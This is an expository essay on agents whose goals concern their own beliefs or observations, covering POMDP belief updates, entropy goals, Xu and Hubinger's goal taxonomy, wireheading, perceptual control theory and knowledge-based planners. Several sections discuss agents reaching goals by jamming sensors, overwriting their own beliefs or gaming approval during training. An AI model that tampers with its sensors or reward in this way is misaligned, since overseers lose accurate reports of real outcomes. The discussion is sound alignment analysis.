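# Goals about an agent's own information state

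## The loop from action to environment to sensor to belief

A goal about an agent's own information state scores what the agent knows, believes or senses, whereas most goals score things outside the agent. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program, an animal or, on a generous reading, a thermostat. Its information state is whatever inside it carries information about the world. Engineers already build agents with such goals. In *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016) work on robots for environmental monitoring and for search and rescue. The robot's planner tries to maximize a reward that rises as the robot's uncertainty falls.

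An agent that is meant to become certain of some fact can do so by observing the world. But its actions also change the world that its sensors read, and so affect the information it receives. The agent may therefore be able to reach its goal by altering the fact or the instrument that measures it.

In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2018) trace this loop to the "function-circle" of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. In the first half of the twentieth century, he described how an animal's responses to stimuli affect the outer world, and how those effects shape the next stimuli. Roboticists now call this the sensorimotor loop.

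### Four kinds of thing and four maps

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on how to model agents and their goals, sorts everything in the loop into four kinds. Environment states are the ways things could stand outside the agent. Observations are what the sensors deliver. Internal states are what the agent carries with it from one moment to the next, and actions are what it puts out. Four maps join these kinds in a circle. Ay and Löhr give each map a Greek letter:

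| Map | Takes | Gives probabilities for |
|---|---|---|
| β, the sensor | the environment state | the observation |
| φ, the update | the last internal state and the new observation | the next internal state |
| π, the policy | the internal state | the action |
| α, the dynamics of the world | the environment state and the action | the next environment state |

The maps return probabilities because sensors are noisy and actions sometimes fail. A deterministic map is the special case in which one output has probability 1. Many versions also feed the last action into φ, so the agent has a record of what it did.

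Suppose a robot controls the cooler in a cold store, a refrigerated room for food. The store is warm, but the robot's memory holds "probably cold". The policy π turns that memory into an action, leaving the cooler off. The world then changes according to α, and an uncooled warm store stays warm. The thermometer, β, reads the store's new state and shows "warm" or, in error, "cold". Suppose it shows "warm". The update φ combines this reading with the old memory to produce "probably warm", which completes one turn of the loop. On the next turn, π starts from the new memory and switches the cooler on. From then on, the thermometer reads a store that the robot has changed.

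Real agents do not alternate so neatly between acting and observing. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat actions and observations as separate streams on a shared clock, since a message can arrive while a robot is still moving or a program is still working out what to do. They trained a simple learning agent to choose among five depths of deliberation, where the deeper ones were slower and more accurate, but the training model treated deliberation as taking no time. When they then let the clock run, the agent picked the slowest depth in 93.6% of episodes and missed its deadline in 79.0%. An agent trained with the clock running missed no deadlines. The cold store has no deadlines, so one action and one observation per turn are enough to model it.

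### History, memory and belief

An agent's fullest possible information state is its history, the complete record of its actions and observations in order. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. Because a history keeps every action and observation, it grows with every turn.

So agents keep a memory of limited size instead. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, require only that the agent can compute the new memory from the old one, the last action and the new observation. Their simplest example is a window that holds the last few observations and actions. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) divides the contents of memory into data cached for later computation, a summary of the agent's present situation, and knowledge about the environment. For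 the robot, these could be a half-finished sum, the estimate that the store is cold now, and how often its thermometer is wrong.

A belief state is a form of memory that lists the probability of each state the world might be in, given what the agent has done and observed. The usual setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) build a POMDP from a set of world states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The observation function gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. The reward function gives the payoff. The process is a decision process because the agent chooses an action at each step, and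 "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. It is partially observable because the agent receives observations rather than the state itself.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent should store a whole list of probabilities, not just its best guess, because it has to take its own uncertainty into account. A lost robot should perhaps stop and ask for directions, but if it stores only a best guess, it cannot tell that it is lost.

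None of this requires the robot to have experiences. "The robot believes with probability 0.7 that the store is cold" means that its memory holds the number 0.7 and that its update and policy use this number as a probability. Similarly, *Agents Situated in Environments*, a textbook chapter on what an agent is, describes a thermostat whose design embeds a preference for a pleasant temperature, though the thermostat arguably does not know it has this preference.

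### Bayes' rule in the cold store

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form that suits an agent with an imperfect instrument:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

The agent needs only its prior probability for H (the one it held before seeing the evidence) and how often the instrument produces this evidence when H is true and when H is false.

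The robot initially assigns probability 0.7 to the store being cold and 0.3 to it being warm. Its thermometer is right 9 times in 10 in either case. The robot reads the thermometer, and doing so does not change the temperature.

The thermometer reads "cold" if the store is cold and the reading is right, with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, or if the store is warm and the reading is wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The total probability of a "cold" reading is 0.66. Given that reading, the probability that the store is cold is 0.63 / 0.66, so the belief that the store is cold rises from 0.7 to about 0.955.

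A "warm" reading has probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34. After this reading, the robot's probability that the store is cold drops to 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.206. The robot now believes the store is probably warm, with about a one-in-five chance that the thermometer is wrong.

The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206, or 0.7 apart from rounding, the same as the prior. This holds for any instrument and any prior. The robot can expect a reading to change its belief, but before it looks it cannot expect the belief to move towards "cold" on average.

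Odds make repeated readings easier to follow. The prior odds of cold to warm are 7 to 3. A "cold" reading multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which gives 63 to 3, or 21 to 1. A "warm" reading divides them by 9. If the thermometer's errors are independent, a second "cold" reading takes the odds to 189 to 1, a belief of about 0.995. Further "cold" readings bring the belief arbitrarily close to 1 but never to 1 itself. Under Bayes' rule, a belief of exactly 1 stays at 1 whatever the thermometer shows later.

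The 0.9 in these sums comes from the robot's model of its thermometer. If the thermometer has broken and now shows "cold" half the time whatever the temperature, a robot that still uses 0.9 will still get 0.955, so a belief state can be badly wrong even when the robot computes it correctly.

Odds also show what a belief state discards. A robot that has read "cold" and then "warm" is back at 7 to 3, where it was before it read anything. The two histories differ, but the difference doesn't affect how likely the store is to be cold. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has it, knowing more about its past actions or observations would tell it nothing more about the current state of the world.

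A short window has no such guarantee. Suppose a robot's memory holds only the latest reading, and the store's temperature does not change. After "cold, cold, cold, warm", the full record supports odds of 189 to 1 that the store is cold. After a single "warm", those odds are 7 to 27. The window holds "warm" in both cases, so the robot must act the same way.

Sinha and Mahajan keep the term "information state" for memories that avoid this kind of loss. Under their definition, the memory and the next action must together be enough to predict both the expected reward and the memory's next value. A belief state meets this definition, but a finite window may not. Li and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a belief state, a full history, a recurrent memory (one that a neural network updates at each step) or a learned summary. The loose sense is more useful for goals about an agent's own internal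 state, since an agent can tamper with a poor memory as well as with a perfect one. The strict sense also has a practical limit, because a belief state requires a model of how the world and the sensors work, which an agent that is still learning may not have.

### When the agent acts as well as looks

In the cold store so far the robot has only looked. When an agent also acts, the belief changes twice in each turn. Lauri and colleagues call the two steps prediction and update. In the prediction step the agent works out where its action has probably taken the world, before any new observation. In the update step it applies Bayes' rule to what it then observes. The full formula, in the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, is

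b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where b is the old belief, b′ the new one, a the action and o the observation. The sum over s, which uses the transition function T, is the prediction. The factor O, from the observation function, is the weight that the observation gives to each state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this loop with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when it stands there, but the other three squares look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts by giving probability 1/3 to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent does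 not see the goal, so it sets the probability of square 3 to zero and scales up the rest, which gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, it gives square 4 a probability of 0.736. Most of that confidence comes from the agent's own movements combined with not seeing the goal.

In the cold store example, the prediction step would raise the robot's belief that the store is cold when it ran the cooler, before the robot read any sensor. The POMDP treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask a question delays the robot, and driving into a wall informs it that the corridor is a dead end.

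### A goal of certainty

To give an agent the goal of being certain, its designer needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy. Suppose an outcome had probability p. Learning that it is the true one resolves log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely outcomes count for more, and the entropy is the average of this quantity over the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Under the robot's prior, learning that the store is cold would resolve about 0.515 bits of uncertainty, and learning that it is warm would resolve about 1.737 bits. The entropy, their probability-weighted average, is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.881 bits. A question with two answers can have at most one bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin toss, so the robot is close to maximum uncertainty. The entropy is zero when the belief is 1 or 0.

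Entropy measures how concentrated a belief is, regardless of which answer it favours. A belief of 0.3 that the store is cold has the same entropy as a belief of 0.7. The formula also has no term for the actual temperature.

Now give the robot a single goal: be certain whether the store is cold. Its score improves as the entropy of its belief falls, so this is a belief-based goal, unlike the goal of keeping the food cold. The robot has several ways to reach it:

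- read the thermometer, as many times as it takes (plain looking);
- run the cooler until the store is almost sure to be cold, or the heater until it is almost sure to be warm (the route through the world);
- jam the thermometer so that it shows the same reading whatever the temperature (the route through the sensors);
- write a 1 over the 0.7 in its memory (the route through the memory).

The four maps cover only looking and the cooler or heater, because actions in the loop act on the environment state and the sensor map β stays fixed. To let the robot jam its thermometer, a modeller has to include the thermometer's condition in the environment state, so that β gives different readings for a working thermometer and a jammed one. Li and colleagues' model allows this, since its state may include the conditions on which the agent gets its observations. Memory is harder to model, because an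 update that follows Bayes' rule can take account of the last action but does not provide for an action that overwrites the belief itself. The modeller must either add a rule for such actions or treat the memory as another object in the store.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* explicitly assumes the boundary between agent and environment that these repairs keep moving. It calls the boundary Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The boundary does not follow from the mathematics. Agent and environment are symmetric in the definitions of *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The robot's memory is a piece of hardware in the cold store wherever the modeller draws the boundary.

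## What it means for a goal to be about the agent itself

If an engineer tells the robot in the cold store to "make sure the store is cold", the instruction could mean that the store should be cold, that the thermometer should show "cold", or that the robot should become certain whether the store is cold. A robot that can interfere with its thermometer or its memory may act very differently depending on which goal it has.

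### What the utility function takes as input

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, sort goals by the input of the agent's utility function, the rule that gives a number to each outcome. At each time t the loop contains an environment state e, an internal state i, an action a and an observation o. A utility function takes some of these as input and ignores the rest. If T is the set of inputs it takes, the agent chooses its actions to maximize

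E[ Σₜ U(those of eₜ, iₜ, aₜ, oₜ that belong to T; t) ]

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over future times. The extra t allows the function to value the same outcome differently at different times. Utility functions with a single input give four kinds of goal:

| Kind of goal | Input | In the cold store | Example agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-based | e | the store is cold | a paperclip maximizer; a utilitarian who does not value himself |
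| Observation-based | o | the thermometer shows "cold" | "virtual reality bot", which builds itself a perfect simulation; a video-game player that values the sight of its score |
| Internal-based | i | the robot's memory holds a probability near 0 or 1 | "meditation bot", which values only inner peace; "happiness bot" |
| Action-based | a | the robot runs the cooler | "twitch bot", which values only twitching; "ditto bot", which repeats whatever it did before |

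A belief-based goal is an internal-based goal in an agent whose internal state is a belief.

An agent's goal can depend on things it never observes, as the paperclip maximizer's does. Xu and Hubinger connect this agent to the world only through a computer. It observes images on a 1080 by 1920 pixel monitor and acts through keystrokes and mouse movements, but its utility function counts all the paperclips in e, including those that never appear on the screen. At the other extreme, Twitch bot's utility depends only on its current action. It has one possible observation, one internal state and two actions, and it gets a utility of 1 for twitching now and nothing for anything later.

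Many agents have mixed goals. A person may value both the state of the world and her own happiness. The value of an answer depends on the question, so a question-answering system's utility function must depend on both its internal state, which holds the question, and its action, which is the answer.

The kinds of goal can also coincide. If a thermometer is never wrong and nobody can tamper with it, it reads "cold" exactly when the store is cold, so a goal about one is in effect a goal about the other. Xu and Hubinger note that many toy agents have sensors like this. The distinction matters when the sensor can err or the agent can tamper with it.

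### Scoring the world through a belief, and scoring the belief

A robot with the goal of a cold store has to work from its belief about the temperature. If u(s) is the utility of state s and b(s) is the robot's probability for it, the robot computes

V(b) = Σₛ b(s) u(s)

Suppose a cold store is worth 10 and a warm one 0. If the robot believes with probability 0.7 that the store is cold, V is 0.7 × 10 = 7. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines the reward of a belief this way, as the expected reward of the underlying states under that belief. The belief appears in the formula only because the robot is uncertain, and the goal is still environment-based.

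A belief-based goal applies a function f to the belief itself. For the goal of certainty, f(b) can be the negative entropy, −H(b), which is −0.881 for the same belief. Planning researchers call this a belief-dependent reward. *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification* (2021) describes it as more general than a reward on states because it can include entropy and information gain.

As the robot's probability of "cold" goes from 0 to 1, V(b) moves along a straight line from u(warm) to u(cold), while the certainty score starts at 0, falls to −1 in the middle, and returns to 0. No choice of u can reproduce that curve, because a straight line that is 0 at both ends is 0 everywhere. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) makes the general point that some belief MDPs (decision processes whose states are beliefs) have optimal policies that are not optimal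 for any POMDP. Some goals about beliefs therefore have no equivalent among goals about the world.

The harder case is a belief-based goal that is also a straight-line function of the belief. Let the robot's score be 10 times its own probability that the store is cold, which equals V(b) for any belief. To compare actions under the environment-based goal, the robot works out how likely the store is to be cold after each one, judging by what it believes now. Under the belief-based goal, it works out what probability its memory will hold after each one. If the robot only takes readings or runs the cooler, and updates by Bayes' rule, the two calculations agree on average, because the average of its later beliefs equals its present prediction. They disagree about writing a 1 into memory. This leaves the chance that the store is cold at 0.7, so it is worth 7 under the environment-based goal, but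 10 under the belief-based goal.

### Information as a means and as an end

A robot whose goal is only about its environment may still make an effort to get information. Suppose the store must be cold by evening, cold food is worth 10, and running the cooler always works but subtracts 2. If the cooler stays off, the temperature stays as it is. Without a reading, running the cooler is worth 8 and leaving it off is worth 7, so the robot runs it. If the robot first reads a thermometer that is right 9 times in 10, it leaves the cooler off after "cold", for an expected 9.55, and runs it after "warm", for 8. Those readings have probabilities 0.66 and 0.34, so the average is 0.66 × 9.55 + 0.34 × 8, or about 9.02. The reading is worth 1.02 to the robot because it can change what the robot does.

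Now suppose the cooler is broken and the robot can do nothing about the temperature. The food's expected value is 7 without the reading and still averages 7 with it, so a robot that values information only as a means has no reason to look. A robot whose goal is certainty values information as an end, so it still has a reason to look, because the reading cuts its expected entropy from 0.881 bits to 0.425 even if it can't use the answer.

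Engineers often want some of each. *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022) gives the planner the reward

R(b, a, b′) = ω₁ E[r(s, a)] + ω₂ H(b′)

where b′ is the belief after the action, the expectation is over the states under b′, and ω₁ and ω₂ are weights. If ω₂ is zero, the planner values information only as a means. A negative ω₂ penalizes the uncertainty that remains, and if ω₁ is zero as well, certainty is the only goal. *Resolving Multiple-Dynamic Model Uncertainty in Hypothesis-Driven Belief-MDPs* (2024) justifies a belief term on the ground that a reward on states cannot motivate an agent to gather information. That is too strong, as the robot with the working cooler shows. A reward on states does motivate looking when the answer could change a decision. What it cannot do is reward the fall in uncertainty itself.

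### What behaviour can reveal

An engineer who finds a finished robot in the store might hope to learn which kind of goal it has by watching it. Xu and Hubinger argue that in most cases this is impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's behaviour amounts to a list of the actions it takes, given its observations and internal states.
2. The agent learns about the world only through observations, so it cannot respond to a difference in the world that makes no difference to them.
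3. An observation affects what the agent does only if it changes the agent's internal state.
4. So for any utility function over the world, one can write a utility function over internal states that leads to the same list of actions.

V(b) from the cold store example shows how to carry out the last step for an agent with a belief state. If we treat V as a score for the belief itself, the new agent makes the same choices as the old one, as long as none of its actions can corrupt the belief. If an action can corrupt the belief, the new agent must be modified to keep making the same choices.

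Xu and Hubinger give the example of Alice, who values the state of the world. She refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, although it would give her better observations than her life does. To reproduce this refusal with a goal about observations, they suppose that Alice intensely dislikes observing herself enter the simulation. The original Alice also refuses drugs that would directly alter her internal state. An Alice whose goal is about her internal state therefore has to intensely dislike the state of having decided to take drugs. This works even if the drug would erase all memory of the decision, because she passes through the disliked state before the drug takes effect.

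Alice would also give her life for someone she loves. They explain this with a goal about internal states and actions together, which assigns immense utility to the act of rescue when Alice believes the person is in danger. The only simple type of goal they can rule out is one based purely on actions, because an agent with such a goal would always repeat its favourite action, while Alice does different things at different times.

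The argument is a sketch. Xu and Hubinger write that it needs "reasonable assumptions" and add in a note that they are not sure which ones. It also works better in one direction. A goal about beliefs can copy a goal about the world, but no set of scores for "cold" and "warm" was equivalent to the certainty score in the cold store. If a robot with a broken cooler keeps giving up food to get thermometer readings, no utility function that counts only food and temperature gives it a reason to. An observer could still describe the robot's goal as being about the environment, but only by counting its memory as part of the environment.

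Xu and Hubinger argue that an agent's behaviour can rule out a purely environment-based goal. In their example, the environment is a single switch, and the agent can flip it or do nothing. Suppose an optimal agent flips it at every step. If the agent valued "on" more than "off", it would leave the switch on once it was on, and likewise for "off".

A reader's comment on the essay points out that a utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes every action optimal, including constant flipping, so a record of what the agent did cannot rule it out. The commenter adds that an observer who knew all the policies the agent counts as optimal could start to rule out some types of goal. For example, an agent whose preference between two states of the world reverses from one internal state to another cannot have a goal about the world alone. The reply grants the point about equal utilities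 and proposes an extra assumption, that no two courses of events have exactly the same utility, but concedes that this may be unrealistic for a simple utility function over states of the world, where ties are common.

The switch example has another gap, because it works only if the utility function stays the same over time, while the general definition allows the function to depend on t. An agent might start with the switch on and value "on" at even times and "off" at odd times. Its goal would be purely environment-based, and its best policy would be to flip the switch at every step. Both gaps strengthen the main argument, since they leave even more goals compatible with the same behaviour.

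The usual solution is to prefer the simplest description. Xu and Hubinger would call an agent environment-based if that gives a simpler account of its behaviour than the alternatives. They compare this to computer science, where any nondeterministic finite automaton (a simple abstract machine) can be converted into an equivalent deterministic one, usually with far more states. Alice is environment-based by this standard, because the other versions of her need special exceptions for simulations and drugs. But Xu and Hubinger acknowledge that they do not have a measure of simplicity.

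For a thermostat, the test identifies a different kind of goal. A thermostat responds to the temperature of a tiny region around its sensor, and each reading puts it into exactly one internal state. Describing its goal in terms of observations is therefore as simple as describing it in terms of internal states, and both are simpler than describing it in terms of the room. Adam Shimi, in *Locality of goals*, an essay on how far from an agent its goal reaches, takes a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The same control mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Dennett argues that as the mechanism gains richer senses, such as a camera and a position sensor, and some ability to reason from them, it fits fewer other jobs, until it makes sense to describe its beliefs as being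 about heat in this room.

Looking for the simplest description of an agent's behavior does not always reveal its goal. Xu and Hubinger point out that a robot with an observation-based goal acts just as it would with an environment-based goal until it discovers that it can fool its sensors. Before then, neither description of its goal needs awkward exceptions, so simplicity does not favor either one. Yet the two goals recommend different actions once the robot makes the discovery. Training can leave the same ambiguity, because a system rewarded for actions that win approval can earn the reward by taking good actions or by arranging its surroundings so that its actions win approval. Xu and Hubinger conclude that engineers need tools for looking inside the agent.

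### Two wireheaders and the reach of a goal

Researchers say an agent is "wireheading" when it gets its reward by a shortcut, like an animal with a wire in the pleasure centre of its brain. Xu and Hubinger distinguish two kinds of agent that do this. An internal-based agent wireheads by changing its internal state, for example with such a wire. An observation-based agent wireheads by changing its observations, for example by building a virtual reality. The internal-based agent may also build a virtual reality, since observations change its internal state, but the observation-based agent typically has no reason to use the wire.

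They think the word "wireheading" is confused, because neither agent is making a mistake. Each is pursuing its own goal, which is not about the environment. They imagine such agents wondering why environment-based agents don't just put wires in their heads. They also ask whether an action-based agent like twitch bot is wireheading, and find that neither yes nor no seems right.

The word "wireheading" is still useful when someone meant the agent to do something else. Shimi observes that a thermostat would "happily wirehead itself" if we do not assume that its goal is a proxy for anything, because the reading is the goal. The householder who bought it can still complain, because she wanted a warm room and the device controls its reading. On this view, "wireheading" describes a relation between an agent and the person who built or uses it.

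Shimi's essay replaces the four kinds with a single scale. A goal's locality is inversely proportional to the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the agent, that contains everything needed to check whether the agent has reached the goal. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be. "Keep the room at 23 °C" is less local, and "nobody in the world dies of cancer" is far less local still. The ball can also extend through time, so a robot that values only its present twitch has a more local goal than one that values its twitching over the next two seconds.

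The scale is meant to predict what might go wrong. According to a summary of *Locality of goals* for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, we should expect wireheading or tampering from agents with very local goals and resource acquisition from agents with very non-local goals, since resources help with almost any large aim.

A long comment under the essay raises several problems with the definition. The radius depends on where things happen to be. If an agent keeps part of its memory 200 miles away, a goal about its own memory has a radius of 200 miles, and the goal of heating a room changes its locality if someone moves the room across the continent. The measure also gives a goal about a single vase on the far side of the galaxy the same locality as a goal about the whole galaxy. These objections seem to me to hold against the measure but not against the four kinds,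 which depend on a goal's input rather than its distance.

The same comment makes a more radical claim, that there are no environment-based goals at all. On this view, an agent can only check its inputs, outputs and internal state, so a goal "about the environment" is shorthand for a goal about those three together. The commenter concludes that people are in the same position as complex thermostats.

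### Behaviour as the control of perception

Perceptual control theory, a school of psychology, rests on a similar claim. In *Behavior* (1973), William Powers argued that our perceptions are the only reality we can know and that all our actions serve to control this perceived world. He modelled living things on the feedback controllers used in engineering.

Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, reprinted an article from *Science* that sets out the mechanism. A sensor turns some quantity into a signal. The system compares this with a reference signal, which plays the part of the goal, and the difference between them drives the system's output. The output pushes the quantity back towards the reference. If d is a disturbance, o is the output, and g and h give their effects on the quantity, then good control means that

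g(d) ≈ −h(o)

In the cold store, if an open door would warm the air by 3 degrees, the cooler cools it by nearly 3. The cooler's output varies all day, but the temperature reading hardly changes. Powers takes this to show that a control system controls what it senses, and that its output is whatever is needed to offset disturbances.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, reasoned that an organism's inputs contain every consequence of its actions that could matter to it, and he applied this to every purpose an organism has. On this view, a pilot who keeps the plane level is holding a picture on a display steady, and the level flight is a side effect that matters to other people. In the terms of the table, all living things would have observation-based or internal-based goals.

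This argument infers an agent's goal from how the agent learns about the world, which does not determine the goal. Suppose the paperclip maximizer can either fake a picture of a million paperclips on its monitor or start a factory that it will never see. It has to use its internal model to compare these options, but it compares them by how many paperclips the model predicts, so it starts the factory. Alice's death for someone she loves raises the same difficulty, since she will not perceive the rescue she dies for. A defender of Powers could answer that she controls her present perception of herself as a rescuer. That is the internal-and-action-based Alice again, and such a description is not correct just because it is always available.

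Powers's own examples also suggest that what an agent controls can be more complicated than a fixed reading. A helmsman may hold the compass several degrees east of the intended course because he remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north. Powers handles such cases with a hierarchy, in which higher control systems set the reference signals of lower ones. But the helmsman is keeping the ship's true course steady, and he works out that course from a reading and a memory, which makes it closer to a belief than to an observation.

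Unlike the argument from indistinguishable behaviour, Powers's theory includes an experiment for finding out what a system controls. Powers proposes guessing which quantity it controls, disturbing that quantity, and comparing the change with the one physics predicts for a system that does not resist. He imagines a soldier standing at attention. A sideways force of 1 kilogram should lift a limp arm by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves by only 1 degree, the soldier is controlling its position. In a reply reprinted in the same volume, the psychologist Hayne Reese objected that Powers had given no adequate empirical definition of a reference signal. The experiment partly meets this objection, because an observer can use it to find the reference level from outside, as the value at which the system stops correcting.

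Warming a cold store's thermometer by hand can distinguish some kinds of goal, because it changes the reading but not the store's temperature. A plain thermostat switches the cooler on. A robot with a camera may recognise the hand and do nothing, which shows that it isn't controlling the raw reading. This doesn't show whether the robot's goal is a cold store or a belief that the store is cold, since the hand changes neither. To find out, the experimenter would have to offer the robot an action that it knows would strengthen that belief without cooling the store.

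## Finding out a fact versus making it true

Logic-based planning has a problem similar to that of the robot that runs its cooler to become certain about the temperature. A logic-based planner is a program that works out a series of actions for reaching a goal, and it describes the agent's information by what the agent knows, without probabilities. If the goal is to find out the colour of a door and the agent has paint, the most obvious way of writing down that goal allows the agent to achieve it by painting the door.

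### Knowing whether

Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, describe an agent's knowledge by a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways things could stand as far as the agent can tell. The agent knows p if p is true in every one of these worlds. They assume that its knowledge is correct even where it is incomplete, so the real world is always in the set. The agent knows whether p if

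K(p) ∨ K(¬p)

where K means "the agent knows that", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Either answer will do, as with a belief of zero entropy. The formula has no term for how the agent came to know, or for whether p was true before the agent started.

The door comes from Petrick and Bacchus's later paper on the same planner, PKS, *Extending the Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*. The door has one of two colours, say red or green. One action senses the colour, and another paints the door. Suppose the goal is only that the agent should know the door's colour at the end. Sensing achieves this, but so does painting the door red, because the agent then knows that the door is red. Each plan takes one action, so a preference for short plans doesn't favour sensing. Petrick and Bacchus set a stricter goal, which rules out painting.

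Sensing and acting change the set of possible worlds differently, and Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot* gives a rule for each. When a robot senses a door's color, it discards every possible world where the door is a different color from the real one. When it acts, it replaces each possible world with the one the action would produce. Both sensing a red door and painting a door red leave only worlds where the door is red, but sensing removes the green worlds, while painting turns them into red ones.

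An agent can change a fact without learning whether it is true. In Thielscher's example, a button opens a closed door and closes an open one. A robot that doesn't know whether the door is open still won't know after any number of presses, because each press swaps the two possibilities. He shows that a robot with no door sensor, which he calls "Blindie", can't plan its way into the room because it never knows whether to press. If the button only opened doors, one press would be enough. An agent can learn a fact by making it true only if its action leads to the same result from different possible starting states.

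### Labels for effects and goals

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built "softbots", software robots that carried out errands with Unix commands and internet services. Softbots spent much of their time looking for things, so their designers needed to distinguish finding something out from changing it. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced UWL, a planning language that labels each effect of an action as causal, meaning it changes the outside world, or observational, meaning it changes only the agent's model of that world. *Representing Sensing Actions* (Golden and Weld, 1996) kept this division in a richer language, SADL, which *Leap Before You Look* (Golden, 1998) used in a planner called PUCCINI.

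Labelling the effects does not determine which of them an agent may use to achieve a goal. In SADL, satisfy(P) requires the agent to achieve P by whatever means possible and to know at the end that P is true. A variant leaves the truth value unspecified, and Golden reads it as a request to find out whether, for example, a file is in a certain directory. But "whatever means possible" also allows the agent to move the file there and then report that it is there.

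A planner searching for a file may end up moving it. The Unix command `ls /papers` lists the files in the directory /papers, so it reveals where the file aips.tex is only if the file is in that directory. Many planners use an action only if it is known in advance to produce the intended result. To find aips.tex with this command, such a planner must first make sure that the file is in /papers, which it could do by moving the file there. But a planner that could move the file would have little need to search for it.

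PUCCINI can instead run the command on the assumption that the file is there and check the assumption afterwards. Golden requires this check to be an observation, because making the assumption true now would not show whether it was true earlier. When PUCCINI was free to check assumptions afterwards, it solved all ten of Golden's test goals. It solved eight when he required any separate checking action to come first, and two when he also stopped an action from checking its own assumption.

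SADL has two further labels for goals. "Hands-off" forbids the agent to change a given fact. "Initially" asks it to know, by the time it finishes, whether the fact was true when it started. For the door, the conditions sort the possible plans as follows, assuming that nobody else has a brush:

| Plan | Know the colour at the end | Know the colour at the start | Know the colour and keep hands off |
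|---|---|---|---|
| Look | yes | yes | yes |
| Paint it red | yes | no | no |
| Look, then paint it red | yes | yes | no |
| Paint it red, then look | yes | no | no |

Petrick and Bacchus express the hands-off goal in a single formula:

(∃x) K*(door-colour = x)

There must be one colour x such that, after carrying out the plan, the agent can tell that the door had colour x at every stage. After looking, PKS infers that the door had the same colour before, because sensing doesn't change colours. Painting can change them, so PKS can't make the same inference after painting, and it rejects the painting plan. The condition "there is one colour x" has to come before "at every stage". If the agent only had to know the door's colour at each stage, it could meet the goal by looking, seeing green, and then painting the door red, since it would know both colours.

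### Why renaming a file takes two times

Most planners could not express Golden's example goal of finding the file currently named paper.tex and renaming it kr.tex. Suppose file A is named paper.tex and file B, in another directory, is named notes.tex. The agent doesn't know where A is.

A goal that describes only the end of the plan might require a file named both paper.tex and kr.tex, which is impossible if each file has one name. If the goal requires only a file named kr.tex, the agent can meet it by renaming B. Splitting the goal into two steps, first having a file named paper.tex and then renaming that file to kr.tex, doesn't help either. The agent can rename B to paper.tex and then to kr.tex.

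The goal has to refer to the start as well as the end:

initially(name(f, paper.tex)) and satisfy(name(f, kr.tex))

In PUCCINI, f means "some file", the same file in both halves. Renaming B to paper.tex is useless because B didn't have that name at the start. The agent has to search until it finds A, and only then can it safely change the name. This problem also arose in the softbot's test goals. Golden gave seven of the ten to XII, PUCCINI's predecessor, which could not achieve two of them because they needed an "initially" label and XII had none.

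An agent can sometimes work out the starting state after it has already acted. Petrick and Bacchus give the case of a healthy lawn and a bottle of liquid that may be poisonous. The agent pours some liquid on the lawn and then looks. If the lawn is dead, the agent can reason as follows:

1. Looking does not kill grass, so the lawn was already dead before the agent looked.
2. The lawn was alive before the pouring, so the pouring killed it.
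3. Pouring kills the lawn only if the liquid is poisonous.
4. Neither pouring nor looking makes a liquid poisonous, so it was poisonous from the start.

If the lawn is still alive, the same kind of reasoning shows that the liquid was harmless. Petrick and Bacchus call this reasoning postdiction. It works only if the agent knows all the effects of its actions and nothing else changes the world. If a neighbour might have sprayed weedkiller, step 2 fails. If the agent pours two suspect liquids before looking, it can't tell from a dead lawn which of them is poisonous.

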